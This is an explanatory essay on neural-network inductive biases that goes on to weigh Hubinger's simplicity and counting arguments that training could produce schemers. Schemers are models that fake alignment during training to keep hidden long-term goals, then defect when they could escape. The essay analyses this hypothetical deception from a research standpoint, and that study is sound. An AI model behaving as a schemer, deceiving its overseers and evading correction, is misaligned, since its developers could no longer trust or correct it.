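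Their networks have one output. Even if the target combines several nonlinear features, these all begin to grow together during the first escape, rather than in stages, and in proportions that the target and the input data fix in advance. This is because the network is nearly linear while its weights are small, and a linear function with one output has only one direction to learn. The theory also requires the output to correlate with the inputs, so it does not cover exclusive or ("one or the other but not both"), where neither input alone correlates with the output.

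*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds that the heads in a solvable model of softmax attention learn sequentially, starting with the directions in which the data vary most. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says the link between the specialization of heads and saddle-to-saddle dynamics is "not yet fully established" in realistic transformers.

### Choosing among solutions that fit

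Learning in a particular order need not lead to a low-rank final solution. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022) gives a small counterexample, in which a two-layer ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs is trained on two examples. The input vectors of the two examples are just over 90 degrees apart. A rank-one first layer could fit both examples if the weight vectors of its two hidden units pointed in opposite directions, with each unit responding to only one example.

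Gradient flow does not find that solution. If a unit responds to only one example, its weights move only along that example's input. Two units that start out responding to different examples therefore end up pointing roughly along the two inputs, about 90 degrees apart instead of 180. Timor and colleagues prove that for any two inputs between 90 and 180 degrees apart with linearly independent outputs, gradient flow from a small enough initialization never reaches an exact fit with a rank-one first layer. Of 288 simulated runs, 79 reached negligible loss, and the first layer had rank two in all 79.

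The example concerns the rank of one layer's weights. A linear network would leave no choice of rank, because two independent inputs with known outputs fix its entire product matrix. The result therefore does not contradict the findings on matrix completion, but it rules out a general rule that gradient descent gives ReLU networks the lowest-rank weights that fit the data. Vardi wrote in a 2022 survey that researchers did not understand "even extremely simple models" in nonlinear regression. For a single ReLU unit, no useful function of the weights describes exactly which solution training reaches, although the solution's norm is at most twice the smallest possible.

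Experiments on classification have found a strong bias toward simple features, which is different from a bias toward low-rank weights. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on data in which several features each predicted the label perfectly, including images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced performance to chance, while scrambling all the others left it perfect. The result held across several architectures, optimizers and activation functions.

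### Depth in ReLU networks and image classifiers

Part of the theory of random products carries over to ReLU networks. For a given input, some units are active and the rest output zero. As long as the same units stay active, the network is linear. Its Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the inputs change the outputs, is then a product of weight matrices with some rows set to zero. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* proves that in random networks, the leading singular values of such products separate exponentially with depth.

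If a random half of the units is active in each layer, chosen independently of the weights, a network of width 100 behaves like a linear network of width 50. By the earlier formula, the second singular value then typically loses about 1% relative to the first with each layer, instead of 0.5%. The paper also shows that strong separation aligns the directions of neighbouring parts of the network, so the singular values evolve almost independently even when the layers are not balanced. But its experiments hold the set of active units fixed, and that set changes in ordinary training.

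Huh and colleagues tested depth in trained image classifiers without enlarging the set of functions the classifiers could compute. They replaced individual layers with several linear layers in a row, which multiply out to a single layer. Their networks were small by 2026 standards. The accuracies, in percent, are on test images:

| Network | Dataset | Original | With extra linear layers |
|---|---|---|---|
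| Six-layer convolutional network, each layer replaced by four | CIFAR-10 | 86.9 | 89.0 |
| Same network | CIFAR-100 | 57.0 | 63.5 |
| AlexNet, each layer replaced by two | ImageNet | 57.3 | 59.1 |
| ResNet10, each layer replaced by two | ImageNet | 62.8 | 63.7 |
| ResNet18, each layer replaced by two | ImageNet | 67.3 | 67.7 |

Replacing each layer of the six-layer network with eight layers gave smaller gains than replacing it with four, and ResNet34 and deeper ResNets showed no gain. This fits the idea that depth helps up to a point and then favours low rank too strongly.

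It is less clear that low rank caused the improvement. The features of the expanded six-layer network had a lower effective rank, but when Huh and colleagues penalized effective rank directly, this added only 0.0 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100. Replacing each layer with two added 2.2 and 4.2 points. They suggest that the extra layers combine a bias of the architecture with a bias of gradient descent, and that an explicit penalty doesn't reproduce this combination.

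### Low rank under a weight penalty

With weight decay, theory gives deep ReLU networks a preference for low-rank weights, provided that training finds the solution with the least weight. Timor and colleagues consider a network with one nonnegative output that fits the data with $k$ layers, each with a Frobenius norm of at most $B$. In the fitting network of depth $N > k$ with the smallest total squared weight, the average ratio of a layer's largest singular value to its Frobenius norm is at least

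$$B^{-k/N}.$$

The ratio is 1 for a matrix of rank one and 0.71 for a matrix with two equal singular values. For $k = 3$ and $B = 3$, the bound is 0.72 at depth 10, 0.90 at depth 30 and 0.97 at depth 100. So at depth 10 the bound still allows most layers to be close to rank two.

The proof keeps the original three layers and passes their single output through a chain of layers with one unit each. These extra layers need very little weight. Nearly all the layers therefore have rank one, but the function is exactly as complicated as before.

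Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, defines a rank for the function a network computes. This bottleneck rank is the smallest number k for which the function can be split into two piecewise linear functions, one mapping the input to k values and the other mapping those values to the output. For a linear function, it equals the ordinary rank. Jacot considers the smallest sum of squared weights that can represent the function, divided by the number of layers. He proves that as depth grows, this quantity approaches a limit between the largest rank of the function's Jacobian and its bottleneck rank, and conjectures that the limit equals the bottleneck rank.

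This extends the linear result, where the weight per layer approaches the rank. However, while a rank-one matrix usually cannot fit the data in a linear network, a nonlinear function of bottleneck rank one can fit any finite training set. It projects the inputs onto a line on which no two of them coincide, then maps each projected point to its required output. A sufficiently deep network with weight decay therefore favours a function of approximately rank one even if the true function has a higher rank. Jacot argues that the true rank can be recovered within a range of depths, and that this range grows with the number of training examples.

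### Low rank without a short program, and the reverse

The same construction shows that a function with low rank can still need a long description. If 1,000 images are each given a random label of 0 or 1, a network can project them onto a line and look up the labels. The function it computes has a bottleneck rank of one, but a program that reproduces the labels must in general contain about 1,000 bits of information. A function can also have a short description and a high rank, as the identity matrix does. For example, a short program can turn a 28-by-28 image upside down, but the bottleneck rank of that function is 784.

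Any function with a single output has a bottleneck rank of at most one, so a preference for low bottleneck rank cannot favour a simple yes-or-no rule over a complicated one. Evidence for a bias towards short descriptions has to come from experiments that measure description length, or something close to it.

### The Boolean-function test

The best-known experiments of this kind use the functions of seven yes-or-no inputs described earlier. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) first estimated the prior over these functions from random weights. They then trained the same kind of network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested it on the other 64. $2^{64}$ functions fit the training data, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance on the test inputs.

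Mingard and colleagues tested whether the prior was responsible for good performance by changing it. In tanh networks, the standard deviation of the random weights affects how complex a typical random function is. When the weights are large, tanh saturates, and small differences between inputs can grow from layer to layer. The researchers compared standard deviations of 1 and 8, training each network from 1,000 random starts per target function until it first fitted all 64 examples. The networks with large weights made many more errors on the test inputs when the target was simple, but both kinds did poorly when it was very complex.

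The networks with large weights still made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but the number of functions of complexity $K$ grows roughly like $2^K$. If each function's probability falls like $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to produce functions at every level of complexity. If the probability falls only like $2^{-K/2}$, functions of complexity 100 are together about $10^{12}$ times as probable as those of complexity 20. The version published in 2025, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, describes the successful bias as one that exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions.

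Mingard and colleagues then predicted the outcome of training from the prior. A function that gives the wrong answer on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits $m$ random training examples with probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. For an error rate of 10% and 64 examples, that is about 0.0012, so such a function must be about 850 times as probable as the true one under the prior to be an equally likely outcome. They grouped functions by complexity and multiplied the prior probability of each group by its probability of fitting the examples. This predicted the complexity of the functions that stochastic gradient descent found, for both weight scales and for several targets. With the smaller weights, the function that gradient descent found most often was typically simpler than the target.

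This is good evidence for a bias towards compressible functions in small networks, because the experimenters changed the bias and performance changed with it. For images, Mingard and colleagues replaced Lempel–Ziv complexity with an estimate of how densely the boundaries between classes lie near the data. Priors that favoured complex functions again went with worse performance on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But a classifier with few boundaries near the data may still need a long program, so the image results support a bias towards smoothness more directly than one towards short descriptions.

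### Gradient descent and random sampling

The prediction works only if gradient descent finds each function about as often as random weights that fit the data would produce it. We can't check this for large networks by drawing random weights, because almost no draw would fit the data. According to the review of earlier work in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Valle-Pérez and colleagues instead used Gaussian processes, which describe very wide random networks, to estimate the probability of each function given a perfect fit. These estimates correlated well with how likely stochastic gradient descent was to find the function. In 2021, Mingard and three colleagues compared the two probabilities across many datasets and architectures and found them equal to a first approximation.

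That agreement is compatible with the gaps in accuracy between Guess and Check and gradient descent in image classification. Prior probabilities span about 38 orders of magnitude across the Boolean functions, so two procedures can agree closely on which functions are likely even if their odds for a particular function differ tenfold, and such differences can affect accuracy. Gaussian processes also leave out feature learning, which happens when the hidden layers change a lot. Mingard and colleagues accept that gradient descent may add useful biases. They claim that the prior explains why overparameterized networks generalize at all, while the training method helps explain why some generalize better than others.

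### Dependence on the activation function and the weights

A network's prior depends on its activation function, the scale of its weights and its depth. In the Boolean experiments, changing the scale of the weights barely affected the bias of ReLU networks towards simple functions, but it changed the bias of tanh networks enough to spoil generalization. In the image experiments, adding layers to tanh networks pushed them further towards complex functions, as larger weights did, and their performance fell. Depth therefore weakened the bias towards simple functions in these tanh networks, although it lowers the effective rank of random linear networks.

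Teney and colleagues reached a more general conclusion in *Neural Redshift* (2024), which compares the functions that different architectures compute with random weights. They argue that neural networks have no inherent simplicity bias, and that any such bias depends on components such as ReLU, residual connections (which let a signal skip layers) and layer normalization (which rescales the signals within a layer). The Boolean experiments are consistent with this, because the networks in which they found a strong bias used ReLU or moderately scaled tanh. Teney and colleagues' conclusion means that an argument about a particular AI system cannot assume a simplicity bias just because the system is a neural network.

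### Large transformers

It is unknown which of these biases operate in a large transformer trained with an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, or how strong they are. The theory of successive saddles mostly describes gradient flow in small models. Transformers combine attention, fully connected layers and skip connections, and Zhang and colleagues leave open which of these parts would take on more units as the solution becomes more complex.

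Theorems about which exact fit training reaches may not apply to language models either, because developers often stop training them long before they fit all their training text. The prior is also hard to measure. Random weights almost never produce a competent language model, and nobody can list all of such a model's outputs and compress them, as one can for a network with only 128 yes-or-no answers.

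The choice of optimizer adds further uncertainty. Huh and colleagues compared Adam with other optimizers only in linear networks. Dragutinović and colleagues found that switching to Muon changed how well a small transformer generalized. Mingard and colleagues think that simplicity bias plays an important role in models such as GPT-4, but that other biases probably account for much of the recent progress in such models.

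## The argument that training selects simple goals

When a table has missing entries, several completions fit the known ones, and the bias of the training procedure determines which completion a network reaches. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger applied similar reasoning to goals in his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He asked whether training will produce a schemer, a model that performs well in training only because doing so serves some other long-term goal. His argument from simplicity has this structure:

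1. Several kinds of model, schemers among them, behave identically in training.
2. The training data therefore cannot decide between them, and the inductive bias of the training process does.
3. Each model consists of a world model, an optimization procedure and a goal, and only the goal differs from one kind to another.
4. A schemer can have the simplest long-term goal available, while the other kinds need a goal that matches what training rewards.
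5. If the inductive bias favours simple models, it therefore favours schemers.

Inductive bias is everything, apart from the data, that leads a learning process to one solution rather than another. The term is broader than implicit bias because it includes penalties in the loss and biases that come from the architecture.

### Models that behave alike

Hubinger explains three kinds of model with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, about three people who follow the Bible. An internally aligned model resembles Christ, who follows it because he already wants what God wants. A corrigibly aligned model resembles Martin Luther, who wants to do whatever the Bible says and studies it to find out. A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, resembles Blaise Pascal, who would rather do something else but follows the Bible to stay out of hell.

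More varied training can distinguish between some goals. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of getting the coin. Moving the coin during training would correct this. But moving the coin would not reveal a schemer that understands what its developers want, because such a model would get the coin wherever it was. Hubinger assumes an extreme case, in which training is so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what the developers want.

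Even so, schemers may not match the other models exactly. Carlsmith points out that a model has no reason to play along until it understands that it is in training. Before then, training penalizes a long-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward. Afterwards, playing along makes sense only if it protects the goal from further change or otherwise brings the model power, and Carlsmith is unsure that it does. If it usually does not, far fewer goals would lead to scheming.

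The three kinds also leave out other models that training could produce. Carlsmith adds models that pursue reward on the current task for its own sake, and models whose goal differs from the intended one but overlaps with it enough to score well. Either kind might have a simple goal without being a schemer.

People who expect different outcomes agree that behaviour in training does not settle which goal a model has. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris list several rival predictions. Powerful AI systems might pursue reward itself, follow a mixture of habits that depend on context, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. The justification for each is that a model with such motives would behave in ways that reinforcement learning rewards.

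### Whether the route matters

Hubinger considers two ways a bias could determine which of the models training produces. With low path dependence, similar training runs all end at essentially the same solution, and general properties such as simplicity determine which one. With high path dependence, the outcome depends on which changes come first and how much each improves performance. He treats these as two ends of a continuum, and in 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

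Hubinger's example of high path dependence is a set of copies of the language model BERT that had further training on exactly the same data but generalized very differently. His example of low path dependence is a case of grokking in which the network ended up with the exact algorithm for an arithmetic task, however long it had spent on poor solutions. But the grokking example included weight decay, and a listener reported that grokking did not happen without it. Hubinger thought that weight decay might bring out a preference already present in the architecture, or that without it the gradient might be too small to change anything. The example is therefore weak evidence that the preference exists without weight decay.

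Hubinger also cites Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent and random sampling of weights that fit the data tend to find the same functions. He infers that most of the bias comes from the random distribution of the weights and the way weights map to functions, and that the details of gradient descent matter little. The experiments support this as a first approximation, but they measured simplicity by how well a network's outputs compress or how smooth its decisions are. They did not measure the length of the code for the algorithm inside the network, which Hubinger uses to compare Christ, Luther and Pascal models that give the same outputs in training.

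If the route training takes affects which model results, Hubinger's argument does not depend on simplicity. He imagines a model that picks up rough goals early in training, such as going right, and gradually learns more about the world. To become internally aligned, it would have to acquire a perfect version of the intended goal before it understands that it is in training. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely. Refining the goal and learning about the world both bring diminishing returns, so gradient descent should improve them together.

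To become corrigibly aligned, the model needs a goal that points to its own knowledge of what the developers want, and the pointer has to be exactly right. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but could be a person.

Producing a schemer takes a smaller change. If gradient descent turns the goal "get coins in this game" into "get coins for ever", a model that understands its training can work out that it should perform well now so that it can collect coins later. It then performs as well as its knowledge allows, whatever its goal is, so the reward no longer changes that goal.

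Carlsmith doesn't see why gradient descent would have to pass through a long series of imperfect goals when it might move straight to one that fits. He also doubts that making a goal longer-term is always a small change. A real model may consist of many entangled habits that all concern the current task, and redirecting them all towards the distant future would take more than editing one goal. Gradient descent also works in small steps, so it will turn a model into a schemer only if the intermediate steps improve performance. Still, he takes this worry more seriously than the argument from simplicity, because there may be so many long-term goals that one of them is close to whatever goal the model has when it begins to understand its situation.

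### Whether the goal is a separate part

The simplicity argument compares only goals, because Hubinger assumes that all the models need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan. He expects conclusions from this simplified picture to apply to real models, although he does not claim that those models will divide neatly into knowledge, planning and goals.

In their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject "goal realism", their name for the view that goals are more fundamental than behaviour and explain it. In their view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and attributing a goal to it is just a way to summarize the resulting behaviour.

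One of their reasons is that a separate goal is inefficient. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that a system able to pursue any goal must keep information irrelevant to its present one and give up shortcuts that work only for that goal. Training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules.

Belrose and Pope also argue that a system can contain an explicit objective without pursuing it in any general sense. A hospital planning system might use a language model to propose many plans for an operation and a classifier to estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, then pick the plan with the lowest score. With enough proposals, the winner will be a plan that happens to get a mistakenly low score, such as cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating. Belrose and Pope see no reason to expect a cunning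 plan to prevent lawsuits, such as blackmailing the administrators into cancelling all surgery.

In the comments on the essay, Carlsmith pointed out that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour. For example, someone buys a flight to New York because they want to go there and have worked out that the flight will take them. He thinks that if AI systems come to plan in this way, their goals will be real enough for the argument. He agrees that scheming is a much stranger hypothesis if "goal" is only a loose description of what a model does.

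John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that evolution also trained whole organisms for a single outcome, yet they turned out very modular. Belrose answered that modularity was too vague to be useful here. Wentworth thought the overall criticism of goal realism was probably mostly true of language models and false of humans. The idea that a system has a separate goal is therefore a hypothesis about particular systems, and it may become more accurate as developers train models to pursue long tasks.

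Even if a model's goal is separate from its other parts, those parts might differ between a schemer and a non-schemer. A schemer has to work out why it should perform well and when to stop, and Carlsmith suggests this could require extra parameters. Asked a similar question during his talk, Hubinger said that a schemer can work out what its developers want each time it runs, using the planning ability it needs anyway, so the result appears in its temporary activations and takes up no space in the weights. On his account, scheming takes extra time but does not make the model more complex.

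### How much simpler a schemer's goal could be

An internally aligned model has to store the whole training objective as its goal, and a corrigibly aligned one has to store a pointer that always leads to the right thing. Both become more complex as the objective does. A schemer needs only a simple long-term goal, such as making paperclips, whatever the objective is. Hubinger concludes that if the objective is complicated enough, the schemer will be the simplest of the three.

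An objective such as "get gold coins in this game" is about as simple as any long-term goal. Hubinger and his co-authors have written that predicting the next word of a text is a similarly simple goal, which is one reason Hubinger worries less about scheming in models trained only to predict text.

*Simplicity arguments*, a section of Carlsmith's report, makes two estimates of how much a simpler goal could save compared with a complicated one, such as following instructions helpfully and honestly. The first is of how many parameters it takes to represent a concept such as honesty. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most about a million parameters, or one millionth of the model.

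But a schemer does not save even that much, because it has to understand honesty to imitate it. The relevant saving is in the extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into its goal. Suppose a model has $2^{50}$ concepts, about $10^{15}$, that could serve as goals. Labels of 50 bits can tell them all apart, so an efficient labelling scheme needs at most 50 bits per label on average. Carlsmith assumes that the simplest suitable goal for a non-schemer has a label of about average length and that each bit takes one parameter. A schemer's simpler goal then saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

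Whether 50 parameters matter depends on how simplicity affects training. If a simpler goal helps only by freeing parameters for other work, the saving is negligible. But Hubinger has in mind a prior under which each additional bit makes a model less probable. If every bit halved the probability, a saving of 50 bits would make a model about $10^{15}$ times as probable. Hubinger says that a disadvantage of 10 bits would be easy to overcome, that one of 10,000 bits might require fundamentally different training methods, and that nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The estimated saving is therefore tiny compared with the model, but a strong enough bias towards simplicity could still favour the simpler goal. Carlsmith asks why anyone should believe that training has such a strong bias.

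If the bias is so strong that training always finds the simplest long-term goal, whatever path it takes, that goal may have nothing to do with the training task. Suppose that "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a model that understands physics. Training the model to collect gold coins should then give it the goal of maximizing hydrogen. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe, and notes that people who worry about scheming usually imagine a goal closer to the training task, such as getting gold things forever.

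A defender of the argument could reply that concepts used often in training become easier for the model to turn into goals. That would rule out hydrogen as a goal, but it would also make the intended goal and reward simpler, since both matter constantly in training. A schemer's goal could still be simpler than these, but its advantage would be smaller.

A strong bias towards simple goals might even remove the reason for scheming. If training keeps simplifying a model's goal even when the model performs well, then performing well does not protect the goal. Hubinger told Carlsmith that a model might still decide to perform well in case it turned out to be the one the bias favours. Carlsmith replied that a model able to see that its goal is not the simplest would know that it is not the favoured one.

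He also questions whether the usual explanation of simplicity bias extends to goals. Preferring simple patterns helps a network predict the world because many real patterns are simple. But goals are not predictions, so unless some goals are objectively correct, a simple goal is no more accurate than a complicated one.

In Belrose and Pope's parody of the simplicity argument, a network that overfits could give the same constant answer to every input outside its training set, which looks simpler than generalizing, so training should favour overfitting. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training examples and then switching to a completely different function does not seem simple. He is right if simplicity is measured by description length, because such a program has to store the examples or some way to recognize them. The parody therefore does not refute the simplicity argument, but it shows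 how easy it is to call a solution simple when looking at only part of it.

The essay's evidence about real networks is more relevant. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues indicate that it could escape. One possible reply, based on Carlsmith's comment, is that a schemer pursues the same goal throughout. Whether the change counts as abrupt then depends on whether the bias acts on outputs or on goals, and Belrose and Pope rely on measurements of outputs.

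### Counting goals

The counting argument often appears alongside the simplicity argument, but it does not require schemers to have simple goals. Hubinger says there is essentially one way to be a Christ and there are more ways to be a Luther, but a Pascal, the schemer in his analogy, can want almost anything. If most well-performing models are schemers, training will probably produce one.

Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning implies that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 gives wrong answers to nearly all the others. The network could have represented such functions too. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out data, and found weights that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better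 than chance on new data.

Belrose and Pope fault the counting argument for relying on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The probability of a schemer then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Counting individual goals makes a schemer almost certain, while counting "schemer" and "not a schemer" as the two possibilities gives 50%.

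In the comments, Hubinger accepted that counting functions leads to the wrong answer, and said that one should count programs, weighted by their length. If a fair coin determines each bit of a program, the chance that it begins with a particular sequence of $n$ bits is $2^{-n}$. Suppose a program for addition takes 20 bits, while one that memorizes the training problems takes 40 bits plus another 100 that determine its answers to new problems. There are $2^{100}$ memorizing programs, but each has a probability of only $2^{-140}$, so together they have

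$$2^{100} \times 2^{-140} = 2^{-40}.$$

The addition program has a probability of $2^{-20}$, about a million times as much. Weighted in this way, the count predicts generalization.

A simplicity prior can favour schemers even when the simplest single model is aligned. Suppose it takes 30 bits to specify that a goal is long-term and 50 more to specify which long-term goal it is, while the intended goal takes 60 bits. Each schemer then takes 80 bits and has probability $2^{-80}$, compared with $2^{-60}$ for the aligned model. But there are $2^{50}$ schemers, with a total probability of $2^{50} \times 2^{-80} = 2^{-30}$, so together they are about a billion times as probable as the aligned model. If the intended goal took only 25 bits, the aligned model would be 32 times as probable as all the schemers together.

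Hubinger has an answer to the parody, but his conclusion depends on bit counts that nobody has measured. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, noted that the calculation also assumes a single acceptable goal. Many other goals might correlate with reward closely enough for a model to perform well without scheming, and including them would weaken the case for scheming. Hubinger agreed that assuming a single goal was a simplification.

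Belrose objected that weighting programs by length is a substantive assumption in favour of short ones, not indifference. Hubinger replied that the weighting follows from giving each bit equal chances. Both descriptions are accurate, since giving each bit equal chances strongly favours short programs. The more important disagreement is whether any of this applies to neural networks. Belrose sees no reason why reasoning about abstract computers should transfer to them. Hubinger said that he would be happy to count settings of a network's weights instead, but that people do not understand that space well enough.

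Greenblatt sketched a counting argument about the goals a network could have. In his sketch, a fixed world model produces a list of predictions about each possible action, the goal is a weighted sum of those predictions, and training adjusts only the weights. A capable model makes many predictions about the distant future, while few combinations track reward almost perfectly. A randomly chosen goal that performs well may therefore be more likely to concern the distant future. Greenblatt assumed that the model has a separate goal and knows what it is, and that selection is so intense that only models deliberately aiming to do well in training survive. He did not think the argument was clear even under these assumptions.

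Carlsmith rejects the strict form of the counting argument because training does not pick models at random. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemer goals for every other suitable goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the possibilities, 100 steps could overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. But this requires something in training to select against schemers, and differences in behaviour alone may not be enough.

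Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. Many different goals could make a model scheme, so we should take scheming seriously unless we have a good reason to expect something else. Belrose and Pope reply that a hazy argument would also have predicted overfitting. Carlsmith accepts this, but does not think it would have been unreasonable to expect overfitting before anyone had seen the evidence.

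He compares the situation to guessing where a man called Bob ate on Saturday, in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Chinese is a reasonable guess. Suppose we then learn that Bob played golf last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. We can infer that he does not choose his entertainment at random, but we learn little about his taste in food. Similarly, we can infer that training has a bias because networks generalize, but we need to know what the bias is before we can say whether it makes schemers less likely.

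Carlsmith's report puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better than human-level model that pursues goals and understands its situation, if developers train it by standard methods. The simplicity argument contributes little to that estimate. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

### The cost of extra reasoning

Hubinger acknowledges that a bias towards algorithms that need little computation would favour internally aligned models over schemers. An aligned model can pursue its goal directly, while a schemer first has to work out that performing well will serve its goal later.

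Hubinger doubts that a preference for speed will help much, because he thinks it produces worse models. He cites double descent, a pattern in which test error rises and then falls again as networks get larger. In a translation experiment, the smallest networks that could fit the training data had the highest test error. Hubinger treats choosing the smallest network that fits as a preference for speed, since small networks can compute less, and he expects developers to keep moving away from it as they build larger models. Carlsmith mentions an objection by Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, that current models do not fit all their training data. If so, the comparison at the point of exact fit may have little relevance to them.

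Carlsmith also tries to compare the extra computation that scheming requires with the parameters that a simpler goal saves. Suppose a model can perform about 10,000 sequential steps of computation for each input and spends ten of them working out that it should play along. That is 0.1% of the computation it could have used on its task. Even by his first and more generous estimate, a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. As a share of what the model has available, the extra computation is at least a thousand times the saving in parameters, and it grows if the schemer must also keep checking whether it could safely defect.

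The calculation is rough. A model might do this reasoning in parallel with its other work, or store the conclusion instead of repeating the reasoning, although a stored conclusion takes up space and so adds complexity. Carlsmith's best guess is that the loss in speed outweighs the gain in simplicity, though he says both could easily be too small to matter compared with ordinary choices such as when to stop training.

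## Which premises need a bias, and how strong a one

Hubinger's argument relies on the inductive bias of training in two premises: that this bias decides between models that behave alike, and that it favours simple models. The other premises describe how the models behave and what parts they have, so their truth doesn't depend on the bias. How strong a bias the argument needs depends on why simplicity matters in training.

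### Simplicity as a means to reward

Carlsmith describes two ways simplicity could affect the outcome of training. In the "contributors to reward" frame, training selects only for reward. A schemer needs fewer parameters to store its goal and gets more reward by using the spare ones for something else. In the "extra criteria" frame, the schemer and its rivals get the same reward, but training still favours the simpler model.

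If simplicity matters only because it raises reward, the argument requires no implicit bias, but the gain in reward must be large enough to affect training. The estimated saving of 50 parameters is unlikely to provide such a gain. In a layer that reads and writes 10,000 features, a single extra hidden unit has about 20,000 weights, 400 times that saving. Any reward a schemer loses in other ways, such as through its additional reasoning, must also be subtracted from the gain.

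If simplicity is an extra criterion, the argument needs a real bias towards simplicity and fails wherever that bias vanishes. Carlsmith mentions a possible sign of such a criterion, a form of double descent that occurs during a single training run. A network reaches zero training error while its test error is still high, and the test error then falls as training continues. Many models have zero training error, so something else determines which of them training produces.

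Hubinger told Carlsmith that the two frames are views of the same question. One can hold the bias fixed and ask which model gets the most reward, or hold the loss fixed and ask which model the bias favours most. Carlsmith is not convinced that this makes the distinction irrelevant. He imagines a buyer who is searching very hard for the cheapest house but also has other preferences that nobody understands well. He would look at the prices to predict which house the buyer will choose.

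A standard formula from information theory puts a number on how closely two models must match before the extra criterion matters. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses it to define the total description length of a function $f$ and the training data $S$:

$$C(f) = -\log_2 P(S \mid f) + K(f).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the data with the help of $f$, and $K(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$. A learner that minimizes this sum chooses an $f$ that is 50 bits simpler only if the data then take less than 50 extra bits to describe. Over a billion training examples, that is 0.00000005 bits per example. So even for a learner with a full simplicity prior, a 50-bit difference between the goals of rival models can decide the outcome only if the models perform almost exactly alike.

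### Which form of bias could carry the argument

When two goals fit equally well at the end of training, the order of learning helps decide between them only if something learned early limits what is learned later. In matrix completion, this happened when the parts learned first already fitted the known entries, and when a network previously trained on other data adjusted only slightly. Similarly, in Hubinger's path-dependent story, a rough early goal survives because the model starts to perform well in order to serve that goal.

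That story is a separate argument with its own premises, because the early goal need not be the one with the shortest description. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger analyses the path-dependent and path-independent cases separately because, he says, we have very little information about how the inductive biases of machine learning work.

A preference among solutions that fit the training data is the kind of bias the simplicity argument needs, because it would determine which of several equally rewarded models training produces. However, the theorems about linear networks concern rank, norms and the number of inputs used. The argument needs a preference for goals with short descriptions, and that preference must hold in large nonlinear networks trained with the optimizers developers use.

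A weight penalty comes closer, because of the theorem that Musat proves. It concerns looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, with weights that are multiples of a fixed number $\delta$. As the function $f$ becomes more complex, the smallest weight norm that can compute it satisfies

$$\min_\theta \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)} .$$

The left side is the number of nonzero weights if each has the smallest possible size. Describing such a network requires listing the position of every nonzero weight, at about $\log_2 K$ bits each. Conversely, one can store a program in these positions, at about $\log_2 K$ bits per weight, and have the network run it. With a suitably chosen penalty, the network with the lowest penalized loss therefore compresses the data about as well as the most probable function under a $2^{-K}$ prior.

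But the theorem cannot determine which of two goals needs less weight when their lengths differ by only 50 bits. For a function of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, and shortening the function by 50 bits removes two or three of them. The theorem guarantees only that the ratio of the two sides of the formula approaches 1, and an error of one percent would be about 500 weights. The theorem also describes the best possible solution, and Musat does not study whether training finds it.

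For networks without loops, Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot that relates the smallest weight norm to the size of the smallest binary circuit. A circuit needs separate gates for every step of a computation, whereas a loop can reuse the same weights. A preference for small circuits would therefore also penalize a schemer's extra reasoning.

The distribution of functions among random weights is the only one of the four forms whose strength researchers have measured in bits. The argument can rely on it only if gradient descent closely reproduces that distribution, but Alexander and colleagues proved that gradient descent can behave quite differently in wide linear networks. Musat also finds that the link between small weights and short programs does not extend easily to random weights. When the weights of ever larger looped transformers are drawn independently, networks with a small norm become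 vanishingly rare if the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit. If that number stays finite, almost none of the networks ever produces an output. Musat leaves open whether the first case could still yield a sensible prior over programs.

### How strong the bias has to be

A simple formula shows how much depends on the strength of the bias. It is an illustration, and nobody has established that training follows it. Suppose that the odds of ending up with a goal $g$, among goals that fit training equally well, fall as

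$$2^{-bK(g)},$$

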